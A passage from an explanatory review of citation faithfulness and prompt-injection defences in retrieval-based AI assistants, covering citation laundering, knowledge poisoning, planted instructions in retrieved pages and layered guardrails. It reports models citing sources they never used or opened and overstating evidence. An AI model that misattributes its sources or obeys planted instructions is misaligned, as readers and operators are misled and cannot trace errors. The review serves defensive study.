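Solving for *s* gives *s* = (*m* + *r* − 1) / (*r* − *f*). On court opinions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 59.8% of the wrong page numbers (*r*) and wrongly rejected 13.1% of valid citations (*f*). With those error rates, a measured support rate (*m*) of 60% would mean a true rate (*s*) of 42%. This is close to a worst case, since a wrong page from the right court opinion is unusually hard to spot. Legal analysts also disagreed with 12% to 16% of Verma's labels, so some of the altered citations may still have been valid.

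Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. This doesn't give a precise error rate, so the audit's percentages could be too low or too high. The gap between relevance and support is better established, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues found a similar gap using different sources and tests, although some of the models were the same.

### Why another study found 11%

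Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found much better support for the summaries above Google's search results. They submitted 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, collected 7,583 summaries, and split those they could check into 98,020 individual claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of these claims. Of all the claims, 7.0% were not mentioned on any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

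Part of the difference from the audit comes from the systems. A Google summary is a short answer with about 13 facts, whereas a research agent combines many pages into a long report. But the scoring rules were also much more generous:

| | Research agents (Onweller and colleagues) | Google summaries (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A sentence with one of its citations | A single fact |
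| Pages that can support it | The page behind that citation | Any page the summary cites |
| Support in broader terms | No separate category | Counts as support |
| Unclear cases | Count as failures | No such category, though conflicting sources count as failures |

Scoring whole sentences rather than single facts could alone account for much of the gap. If a sentence contains five facts, and each independently has an 89% chance of being supported, the chance that all five are supported is 56% (0.89⁵), which is within the audit's range.

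Amani and colleagues checked the same answers under several rules for which pages count as support, and the results varied widely. The strictest rule counts only the citation directly after a claim, which is the one a reader would follow to check it. Under that rule, only 30% to 46% of claims were supported. Many of the others were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer, or by a search result that the answer never cited. Even when all of these pages were counted, 15% to 20% or more of the claims had no support.

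Xu and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly than the audit did. People agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts, and the judge was too lenient in the other two. But the researchers didn't download social media pages, so they may have counted some supported claims as failures. If those pages supported every failed claim in the summaries that cited them, the failure rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some claims about weather forecasts and school closures were also wrongly counted as failures because the pages had changed before the researchers downloaded them.

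### Newer models

The models in the audit are no longer the latest. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested newer ones in October, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. It examined reports' conclusions rather than their individual facts. A conclusion can have a supporting citation and still claim too much, for example by turning a result from one experiment into a general rule.

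For each conclusion, one language model searched all the report's sources for supporting evidence, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1, for an accurate statement of the evidence, to 5. The researchers call a conclusion materially overstated if it scores 3 or more. On the largest set of questions, the share of conclusions that were materially overstated was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

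These shares may be too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. They also can't show whether models have improved since the audit, because the audit measured something different.

The agents often cited pages they hadn't opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna otherwise relied mostly on search excerpts, typically about 585 characters long. An excerpt may contain a striking result but leave out the conditions under which it holds.

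Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full text of the cited pages and instructed them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The full text alone reduced the shares only to 23% and 51%, respectively, and the instructions alone only to 26% and 44%.

Within each system, reports that cited more documents were hardly more likely to overstate their conclusions, which complicates the explanation that too much information causes the errors. An operator who limits the number of searches might prevent some mixed-up facts but also leave out evidence that would qualify a claim.

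Keeping the original text available while the model writes seems more promising. In one system that Hirsch and colleagues studied, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose in the component that assembled the reports from other components' notes. Most of these errors were faulty or missing citations, but about 31% were claims that the notes didn't support. Two simple changes raised citation recall by 5%: replacing the notes with extracts from the sources, and adding an instruction not to use information without a citation.

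### Supported claims can be false

An agent's sources can fully support its claims and still be wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that a claim can be fully supported by an outdated medical guideline. Sources on the open web may also be written by AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and a detector classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Such text isn't necessarily wrong, but it may repeat a model's mistake, which another model then cites as evidence.

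*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the source's reliability. Knowledge poisoning can pass every check on the citation itself. If the shop's assistant cited the outsider's ticket for the false one-year refund period, the link would work, the quote would be exact, and any competent judge would find that the ticket fully supported the claim. To block the false claim, the shop would need a rule about sources, such as accepting only its own policy documents as evidence of its policy.

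## Citations to passages the model did not use

Even a citation that passes a support check may not show where the model got its claim. The shop's assistant could write "30 days" because that period was common in its training data, then cite the refund policy because the two match. The kettle buyer would get the correct answer, but if the shop later shortens the period to 14 days, the assistant may keep writing "30 days" and cite the new policy for it.

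*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls it post-rationalisation when a model answers without regard to the retrieved documents, then cites one that seems to fit.

### Supported but unfaithful

Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The cited document is among those the system retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
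- The document had a causal influence on the statement.

Support checks cover only the second condition. To illustrate the third, suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin after receiving two documents, one that states this and one that only praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model took the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If it took the answer from its training and cites the first document because it matches, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it cites the second document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is both incorrect and unfaithful. The first two cases produce the same text, so nobody can distinguish them by examining the answer.

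Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for documents to cite. Wallat and colleagues consider such citations unfaithful by design, since the documents could not have influenced the answer. Citations that a model writes along with the answer may be faithful, but this is not guaranteed.

The definition implies two tests. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant text elsewhere and the answer stays the same, the model should still cite the same passage. The planting test uses the second idea.

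### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues first ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took a short phrase from an answer, often just a name, added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was chosen at random, 57% if the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

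Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. Their version has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. Software takes the four consecutive words of a sentence that contain the most characters, and copies them to the end of a passage which that sentence didn't cite.
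3. The model answers again with the same prompt. Software finds the new sentence that best matches the old one and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

The passage the model originally cited stays in the context. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary.

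### What the control reveals

A raw count of such cases could mislead, because the model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate without planted words:

effect of planting = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

The researchers put the four words in three different places, and the second term differs greatly between them. For a retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited, the term is zero by construction, because removing the words restores the original context, where the model hadn't cited that passage. For a passage swapped in from an unrelated question, the researchers had to measure the rate, and the model cited the passage in 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%.

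The third place was a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited these passages less often after the planting. Without any planted words, the citation rate was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the answer cited and they counted a citation anywhere in the answer. With the planted words, the rate was 79% to 90%, depending on the set of questions, a drop of 10 to 21 percentage points. The high raw rate came entirely from how the test selected the passages.

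The same data showed a real effect. Planting moved 11% to 20% of the citations on the sentence that supplied the four words, but only one of the four question sets had enough suitable questions to make this estimate reliable.

The original experiment had no such control. Its 55% figure for documents already cited elsewhere may not have the same flaw, since Wallat and colleagues looked for a citation on the selected statement, but they can't rule the flaw out. Their results also left out cases where the phrase didn't reappear. Counting all 1,344 tests with random documents lowers the 12% to about 9%, close to the 11% that Khan and Bhuyan measured for unrelated passages on the same collection of questions. For relevant but uncited documents, the same correction lowers the 57% only to 36–40%, still far above the 14% for the smaller model. The two experiments chose their phrases and documents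 differently, so the gap doesn't show that Command R+ is less faithful.

### Rewarding correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The training used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended mainly on whether the final answer matched a reference answer. The table gives the share of citations that moved to a previously uncited passage, with a 95% confidence interval for the original model.

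| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% (10.4–17.8%) | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (6.2–12.0%) | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (11.8–18.2%) | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (1.8–3.9%) | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

In the first three sets, which use passages from Wikipedia, 145 of the original model's 1,123 citations moved, or about one in eight. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and the researchers couldn't establish which of these differences explains its lower rate. An operator therefore can't assume that a rate from one collection holds for another.

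Training on correct answers brought no detectable improvement. Eleven of the twelve comparisons with the original model showed no statistically significant difference. In the twelfth, R-Search did 3.0 percentage points worse on RAGTruth. This makes sense, because an agent that found the right answer lost no reward for citing the wrong passage.

The null result is weaker than it first appears. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points, which on NQ and HAGRID would mean halving the rate. For Search-R1 on NQ, the data are still just compatible with a fall from 14% to about 7%. The agents were also given five fixed passages, although they were trained to run their own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the two models' results there cover different sets of questions.

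Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to training and penalising the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would take little compute, since it needs no second model as a judge. But the test always puts the words at the end of a passage, so a model might learn to ignore the ends of passages without citing any more faithfully. Varying the position, which the researchers suggest for future tests, would make that shortcut less useful.

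### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan write that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions, but their test measures how often the model cites a decoy. The model may have used the Ledger article the first time and wrongly cited the cartoon the second time. A citation that doesn't change may also be unfaithful, if the model answered from memory and the article matched the answer better than the decoy did. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than the measured rate.

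Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following the prompt, which tells the model to answer only from the passages. After planting, the altered passage does contain some of the claim's words. This interpretation is hard to accept in the Ledger case, where the added words don't name the film, but four words may sometimes state a complete fact. The researchers haven't checked by hand how often that happened.

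A model's citations can also change by chance. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) reran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on identical inputs and found that 15% of its decisions on whether to cite a page changed. Khan and Bhuyan avoided this problem by making their model always choose the most probable next token, so that the same context produced the same answer. Anyone who repeats the planting test on a commercial model with random sampling will need to run each version several times.

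A model with 7 billion parameters is also small by current standards, and larger models may be harder to distract. Selvam and Ghosh provide some evidence from a larger model. They recorded GPT-5.4's web searches and found 113 pairs of pages in which both pages supported the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair twice, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists, without changing the facts. The version with headings and lists received 0.5 more citations per answer than the prose version, but the total number of citations didn't rise and the competing page lost almost none. The change in how often the rewritten page was cited at all was too small to be conclusive.

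So presentation also affects which source a much stronger model cites. But both pages supported the fact, so either citation would have been correct, and the experiment measured which page the model cited, not which one it used. It doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would cite a cartoon for a fact about a film.

### Inside one model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can study which internal components lead it to cite. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open-weight model. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated document of similar form. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other, a method called activation patching, and measured how much more likely the model was to open a citation than to end the sentence. If copying one component's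 activations restores the citation, that component helps produce it.

Many components contributed to the citation. The early layers appeared to detect that the document and the question mention the same thing, such as Uganda in a question about its capital. The question's wording was identical in both runs, yet changing the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or prevent the citation. Disrupting certain single components in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, whereas restoring one typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Citing seems to require several signals at once.

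The activations at the answer were not among the most decisive, although they should matter a great deal if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that a simple matching process may produce the citation alongside the answer, without depending on how the model found the answer. In another experiment, they amplified by 20% the components that favour citing. This restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers, which fits their suggestion.

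The evidence for two separate processes is still incomplete. The unrelated documents were on entirely different subjects, so the comparison was bound to highlight whatever part of the model detects a shared subject. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would have been a harder and more informative test. A model that does use the document could also sensibly start by detecting its subject. Van Dort and Heuss didn't map how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. They mostly tested one document at a time, in one model.

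### Wrong answers with trusted citations

If a model chooses citations partly by surface features, an attacker may be able to influence the choice. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) studies an attacker who controls one retrieved source and wants the assistant to give a false answer while citing a different source that readers trust. Guo calls this citation laundering. The other sources remain unchanged, and at least one still supports the correct answer. In the shop example, the assistant would repeat the outsider's false one-year refund period and cite the shop's own refund policy for it.

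The attack has to meet three conditions:

- **Retrieval:** the retriever returns the attacker's source.
- **Generation:** the model gives the attacker's answer, despite the correct evidence in its context.
- **Citation:** the model attributes that answer to the trusted source.

The first two come from PoisonedRAG, and the third is new. Guo tested them on six small open-weight models, using 100 questions from each of two public collections. Each question came with three sources, one of which the attacker replaced. The table gives results on the MultiModalQA collection for the strongest version that contained no instructions. "Trusted source cited" is the rate without an attack.

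| Model | Correct without attack | Trusted source cited | Attacker's answer | Attacker's answer citing the trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 46% | 25% | 68% | 13% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 11% | 1% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 65% | 91% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79% | 60% | 80% | 9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 80% | 41% | 88% | 27% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 61% | 36% | 85% | 64% |

Guo's main figure is the rise from 1% to 68% in the first row. It counts only the attacker's chosen false answer, because this model was often wrong anyway. Getting a false answer was much easier than controlling the citation. When the attacker's text included an explicit instruction, laundering by Gemma-4-E4B rose to 84%, but a detector would be more likely to notice an instruction.

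Guo concludes that models which cite more are more vulnerable, but the table supports this only weakly. Qwen2-VL-2B hardly ever cites and can't launder, but the other five models show no clear relationship between citing and laundering. Without an attack, Qwen3-8B cites the trusted source more often than Gemma does, yet it launders far less.

The experiments put the attacker's source directly into the context. In a separate test with only about 500 documents, a retriever ranked the attacker's text among the top five for 97% of questions. A page on the open web would face far more competition.

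Guo also measured which source most influenced each answer. Of the first model's 13 laundered answers, the attacker's source had the most influence in only 5, and the trusted source that the model cited had the most in 7. Guo therefore treats 5%, not 13%, as the main result for this model. But the measure covers the whole answer, so a trusted page can have the most influence by shaping the wording even when the false claim comes from the attacker. The 13% figure is the better estimate of the harm, because a reader would have received a false answer with a credible citation in all 13 cases.

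### Checking support and checking cause

A support check should work well here, since the trusted source doesn't contain the false answer. Guo's checker rejected 11 of the 13 laundered answers. But it also rejected 29 of 49 answers with citations when there was no attack, which made it unusable in practice. Many of these errors involved sentences that named a source without making a claim to check.

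Guo further objects that a support check can't distinguish laundering from an honest mistake, because it never examines the source that caused the answer. Someone investigating an attack needs that distinction, but an operator who only wants to stop unsupported answers doesn't. A more accurate judge, such as the one Xu and colleagues used for Google's summaries, might make the check practical.

Guo's own defence looks for the cause. It removes each source in turn and calculates how much the model's probabilities for the words of its answer change:

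influence of source *i* = KL(probabilities with all sources ‖ probabilities without source *i*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The defence then compares the cited source with the most influential one:

citation gap = highest influence of any source − influence of the cited source

Suppose the shop's assistant promises refunds within a year and cites the refund policy. If the outsider's ticket has an influence of 4.0 and the policy 0.5, the gap between them is 3.5. If the policy had the most influence, the gap would be zero. When the gap exceeds a threshold, the system removes the most influential source and generates a new answer. This takes four passes through the model with three sources and eleven with ten.

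| Attack on Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Laundering before | Laundered answers caught | Laundering after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an explicit instruction | 13% | 77% | 3% |
| Without instructions | 13% | 46% | 7% |
| Without instructions, adapted to the defence | 21% | 43% | 12% |

The defence wrongly flagged 6% of the answers with citations in the first test and 15% in the second. Without instructions, it roughly halved laundering, but an attacker who knew about the defence brought laundering back almost to the original level. The attacker's adapted text was not much harder to detect, but it produced more laundering to begin with.

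The defence did worse on models that cite often. In Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, the gap was frequently large even without an attack. The defence caught nothing when the threshold was high enough to tolerate this, and wrongly flagged 28% to 45% of answers when the threshold was zero. In normal use, therefore, these models often cite a source other than the most influential one. The planting test also gave evidence that citations are a poor guide to what the model used.

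Removing one source at a time can also underestimate the influence of two passages that state the same fact, because the model can still rely on one after losing the other. The method requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

### Who can get cited

Citing a source that an attacker can write to is a more direct risk. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, measured how often AI search systems do this in answers about politics. In September 2025, they collected 4,200 answers from OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models about the policies of 14 parties in the United States and Japan. They then grouped the cited sites by how hard it is to publish on them. Social networks and blogs have a low barrier because anyone can post on them. News sites and companies have a medium barrier because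 editors decide what appears, and universities and governments have a high one. The parties' own sites formed separate categories.

For Japanese parties, 61% to 63% of citations led to the party's own site, compared with 27% to 44% for American parties. Gemini relied most on sites with a low barrier, which made up 31% of its citations in the American answers and 20% in the Japanese ones. The text of these sites tended to match the answers less closely than the parties' own pages did, so a cited page doesn't always have much influence on the answer.

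The same group repeated the study with new questions in May 2026. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu, 2026) found that sites with a low barrier now made up 0.1% or less of GPT-5's citations, but still made up 13% of a newer Gemini model's American citations and 17% of its Japanese ones. The questions had also changed, so the figures don't establish a trend.

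Answers about governing parties were more exposed. When the question was about the Republicans, fewer than 1% of Claude's and Gemini's citations went to the party's own site, compared with about 20% for the other American parties. Telling the systems about the user's political views made almost no difference. Much of the exposure seems to come from the search step, because ordinary search results for the same questions also contained few pages from the governing party.

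Neither study attempted an attack, so these figures measure only the opportunity for one. They are also approximate, because the categories ignore differences within a site or a profession. And they count only cited pages, whereas in laundering the attacker's page affects the answer without being cited. Because that page isn't cited, a laundered answer would meet a requirement that every citation about refunds lead to the shop's own policy. The shop would also have to keep outsiders' tickets out of the context when the assistant answers policy questions, or check that the cited policy supports the answer.

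### What a reader finds at the link

| What happened | What a careful reader finds | What the reader can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered from memory and cited a supporting passage | Full support | That the passage didn't influence the answer |
| The model cited a passage that only shares words with the answer | The right words, but no support | Where the answer came from |
| An attacker laundered a false answer | A trusted page that doesn't state the claim | That another document supplied the claim |
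| The model used and cited a poisoned document | Full support | That the claim is false, unless another source contradicts it |

Checking the link helps most in the second and third cases, but only if the reader looks for the claim itself. Someone who searches the page for a familiar phrase could accept the Batman cartoon as a source about Heath Ledger. In Guo's tests, the trusted page was a genuine source for the question and supported the correct answer, so its title and topic would look right to a reader skimming it.

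A reader who notices the problem will probably report the cited page, but the error came from another passage. Shop staff investigating a false promise of refunds within a year would open the refund policy and find the correct period there. They would have no reason to suspect the outsider's ticket unless the application had logged every passage it gave the model.

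## Stacking the guardrails: a three-layer defence measured layer by layer

An attacker can get past each of the guardrails described so far, but getting past several should be harder. How much harder depends on whether the guardrails miss the same attacks. If two filters each let through half of all attacks, together they might let through a quarter, but they will still let through half if both miss the same ones.

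*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tested three layers of defence in every combination. Layer 1 screens the user's question, layer 2 scans and tags the retrieved passages, and layer 3 audits the finished answer.

### One request through three layers

The system handles each request in a fixed order:

1. Layer 1 normalises the question, compares it with a list of attack patterns, and runs a small classifier that scores how much it resembles known attacks.
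2. Depending on the result, layer 1 rejects the question, replaces the suspicious part with a placeholder, or lets the question through with a warning flag.
3. The retriever fetches three passages. Layer 2 compares each with a shorter list of patterns, and removes or marks any that match.
4. Layer 2 tags every part of the context as coming from the operator, the retriever or the user, and adds an instruction that explains which source outranks which.
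5. The model writes an answer.
6. Layer 3 checks the answer for text close to the operator's instructions, for signs that the model has accepted an injected role, and for harmful content. It also measures how far the answer's embedding lies from that of a normal answer.
7. The system delivers the answer, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. A warning flag from layer 1 also triggers a review.

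The layers add a median of 61 milliseconds to each request, not counting the model's own time.

The ranking in step 4 puts the operator first, retrieved text second and the user last, whereas model developers generally train models to give retrieved text the least authority. In the imaginary shop, the outsider's ticket (passage 3) would outrank the kettle buyer. The ticket would also carry the same tag as the refund policy, because the tags record how text entered the context, not who wrote it.

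### Eight combinations

The researchers built a customer-support assistant with 500 product documents and ran it on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They tested it with 224 harmless questions and 284 attacks meant to override the operator's rules, extract confidential text or produce forbidden content. The table shows averages across the three models and the attack success rate expected if the layers worked independently.

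| Layers in use | Attack success | Expected if independent | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | | 0.0% |
| 1 | 44.2% | | 5.1% |
| 2 | 51.8% | | 1.3% |
| 3 | 38.6% | | 6.7% |
| 1 and 2 | 31.5% | 32.1% | 5.8% |
| 1 and 3 | 26.7% | 23.9% | 6.9% |
| 2 and 3 | 22.4% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 11.3% | 17.3% | 4.8% |

The third column follows from the single-layer results. Layer 1 cut attack success from 71.4% to 44.2%, so it let through 61.9% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Layer 2 let through 72.5% and layer 3 let through 54.1%. If each layer let through the same share whatever the others had already stopped, the full stack would give:

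71.4% × 0.619 × 0.725 × 0.541 = 17.3%

The measured 11.3% is better than the result expected from independent layers. With 284 attacks, its margin of error is about 4 percentage points, and the true margin is wider because many of the attacks paraphrase one another. The three layers therefore probably do better than independent layers would, but this is not certain.

Layers 1 and 2 together did about as well as independent layers would. Layers 1 and 3 did slightly worse than that, probably because both catch the same crude attacks. Ahmed and colleagues say the warning flag that layer 1 passes to layer 3 is an advantage over guardrails that work separately, but the result for this pair shows no benefit from it. Layers 2 and 3 did better than independent layers would, which would make sense if layer 2 stopped attacks in passages whose effects are hard to spot in an answer.

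That explanation can't account for the result with all three layers. Adding layer 2 to layer 1 lowered attack success by 12.7 points, but adding it to layers 1 and 3 lowered it by 15.4 points. If each layer stopped a fixed set of attacks, layer 2 could not have stopped more in the second case, because any attack that gets past layers 1 and 3 also gets past layer 1 alone. The difference between the two reductions is about eight of the 284 attacks.

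One possible reason is that layer 2 filters text and also adds tags that change what the model writes. If the model only partly follows an instruction, layer 3 may recognise the answer more easily. The experiment didn't test this, and the difference is small enough that errors in the figures could also explain it.

The pair without layer 2 resembles many commercial products, which check only the user's question and the final answer. Uber's guardrail for its customer-facing agents works this way. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) treat planted documents as outside the guardrail's threat model and write that it doesn't inspect the agent's intermediate actions. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, adding layer 2 to the pair cut the attack success rate from 26.7% to 11.3% and added 11.5 milliseconds per request.

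### Claims that the figures contradict

Ahmed and colleagues claim that the layers' combined effect exceeds the sum of their individual effects, but their own figures show that it was smaller. Separately, the layers lowered attack success by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 points, a total of 79.6. Together, they lowered it by 60.1. The combined effect could not have exceeded the sum, because attack success was only 71.4% to begin with. It is fairer to compare the combined effect with what would be expected if the layers worked independently, and by that standard the stack did well.

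The false positive rates are harder to explain. The full stack reportedly misfired on 4.8% of harmless questions, and layer 1 alone on 5.1%. Layer 1 examines each question first, so any harmless question it stops on its own should also count against the full stack. The difference between the two rates is less than one question in 224. Layers 2 and 3 without layer 1 misfired on 7.4%, about six questions more than the full stack, although adding a filter shouldn't have prevented any misfires. Judging by the rates for its parts, the full stack should have misfired on between 7.4% and 12.5% of harmless questions, depending on how much the layers' mistakes overlap.

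According to the paper, the false positive rate fell because layer 2 removes injections before they reach layer 3. But the rate counts only harmless questions, which contain no injections. Different thresholds for the full stack could have lowered it, but the paper describes one set for all combinations. Layer 1's rate of 5.1% is also odd. Its verdict doesn't depend on which model answers, so the rate should correspond to a whole number of questions out of 224, but 11 would give 4.9% and 12 would give 5.4%.

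The paper's attack counts are also inconsistent. The listed sources are 612 attacks from public benchmarks, 188 written by hand and 1,440 paraphrases, a total of 2,240. The paper's table gives 2,840, which leaves 600 unexplained. The paper also describes the 2,240 harmless questions as equal in number to the attacks, which matches the total of the listed sources but not the table.

GPT-4o wrote two paraphrases of each original attack, and the paper does not mention keeping versions of the same attack together when splitting the collection into training and test sets. Layer 1's classifier may therefore have trained on close variants of the attacks in the test set.

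### What the test counted as a success

Layer 3 had an advantage in the scoring because, for two of the three kinds of attack, it blocked almost exactly the answers that would have counted as successful attacks. The researchers counted a leak when an answer's similarity to the operator's instructions reached 0.85, which is also layer 3's threshold for blocking. They counted forbidden content when Llama Guard 2 classed the answer as unsafe, and layer 3 also uses Llama Guard 2. Both the guardrail and the scorer could have missed an answer that revealed the instructions in very different words.

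The leak test also compared answers only with the operator's instructions. It would have missed the assistant disclosing another customer's phone number, so it can't show how well the stack protects personal data.

Only 100 of the 284 test attacks were indirect, and layer 1 can't detect those. Thirty-two attacks got past all three layers. Ahmed and colleagues attribute eight of them to planted passages that hinted at an instruction without stating it as a command, so at least 8% of the indirect attacks succeeded. They describe five others as spread over several turns of a conversation, although every test consisted of a single turn.

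The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and attacks succeed much less often against newer ones, even without the added layers. With all three layers, the attack success rate was still higher than for any of the 13 models in the public competition described earlier, where the highest rate was 8.5%. The attacks were different, so the comparison is rough. But an operator with a newer model can't expect the same stack to cut the success rate by 60 points, because far fewer attacks succeed to begin with. The paper's conclusion that a stronger model helps only marginally also looks out of date, now that developers train models specifically to resist injection.

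None of the attackers used knowledge of the defence to adapt their attacks. When attackers did so against *TriShieldRAG* (2026), its three layers failed together.

### Adding a citation check

The assistant that Ahmed and colleagues built had no citation requirement, but Guo and Wei (2026) tested one together with input sanitising in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*. They created 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts, with instructions hidden in five ways, and tested several older open-weight models on them. The citation rule required a source for every sentence, and the system regenerated any sentence without one.

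| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 24.9% |
| Normalising characters | 21.3% |
| Removing hidden page elements | 13.1% |
| Both, plus the citation rule | 4.7% |

The citation rule seems to have prevented some injections that sanitising missed. One of the five methods of concealment succeeded 9.6% of the time, and neither form of sanitising had much effect on it (9.4% and 9.3%). With all the defences on, the rate fell to 5.1%. The rule may help because a sentence that carries out an attacker's command often has no evidence to cite. On 2,350 real web pages, rewording the attacks raised their success rate against the full set of defences from 4.3% to 5.4%, but Guo and Wei didn't test attackers who knew the system's prompts.

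This rule only required a citation to be present. A stricter system also checks whether the cited passage supports the claim, and withholds the answer if it doesn't. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis on UK building rules, tested such a check. Its assistant used LightRAG, which retrieves passages and builds a graph of the things they mention and how these are related. The assistant answered 150 questions on matters such as the minimum width of an escape stair. With no defences and five false passages planted per question, it gave the attacker's value for 33 of the 150.

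After adding three layers, He tested all eight combinations, as Ahmed and colleagues did. The first layer admitted only passages from a register of official documents. The second compared the graph with a table of official values, and the third checked each answer against the evidence it cited. The full stack met the target for attack success that He had set in advance, but largely by refusing to answer. Combinations with the citation check refused 69% to 80% of the questions under attack. On clean documents, the check reduced accuracy by up to 74 percentage points. In the main experiment, it never flagged an answer as contradicted by a source, only as unconfirmed.

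The register of documents did not measurably reduce accuracy in the version He mainly used. He concludes that nobody should report a low attack success rate without the refusal rate. The refusal rate matters especially for indirect injection, where the person asking is not the attacker. If layer 3 blocks the shop's answer because of passage 3, Ahmed and colleagues would count that as a successful defence, but the kettle buyer still doesn't know whether she can get a refund.

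### Adding redaction

A Romanian government agency has redacted a real archive of support tickets. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes an assistant that finds solutions in 15,073 old tickets. Software replaced personal data with labelled placeholders before adding the tickets to the search index. One pass made 64,701 replacements in 81% of the tickets.

The assistant's answers improved when placeholders replaced real values in its context. It had tended to copy an earlier person's details into a new draft, but with placeholders it wrote a general template that staff could fill in. The evaluation had only 21 questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the explanation is plausible and would apply to the shop too.

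The redactor also missed personal data and masked words it should have kept. During a test, the assistant gave a technician's full name because the redactor's list contained usernames but not the full names used in ordinary prose. The redactor also mistook two common Romanian words for usernames and masked them throughout the archive. By the time staff noticed, eleven days later, it had damaged about 3,000 passages.

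According to Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking*, the company switched off masking for its Agentforce product because it slowed the agents down and interfered with their planning, and many customers reported less accurate answers. For example, an agent needs an account's details to find similar accounts. Salesforce instead relies on access controls, on agreements that model providers won't retain data, and on hosting some models itself. The last two protect customers' data from the model provider but don't protect against injected instructions, which work the same way wherever the model runs.

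### The refund request with every guardrail

None of these experiments combined injection screening, redaction and a citation check, so this example is reasoning, not a test result. Suppose the shop installs all three, and its retriever returns four passages for the kettle question: the refund policy, the old ticket with another customer's name and phone number, the outsider's ticket with its planted instruction, and the delivery record. Restricting searches by user would have kept out the old ticket, but the shop hasn't done that.

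| Step | What happens | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Screen the question | The question passes | Retrieved text could change the guard's verdict |
| 2. Retrieve and log | Four passages arrive, and the log records each one's number, version and author | Staff may need to trace an error later |
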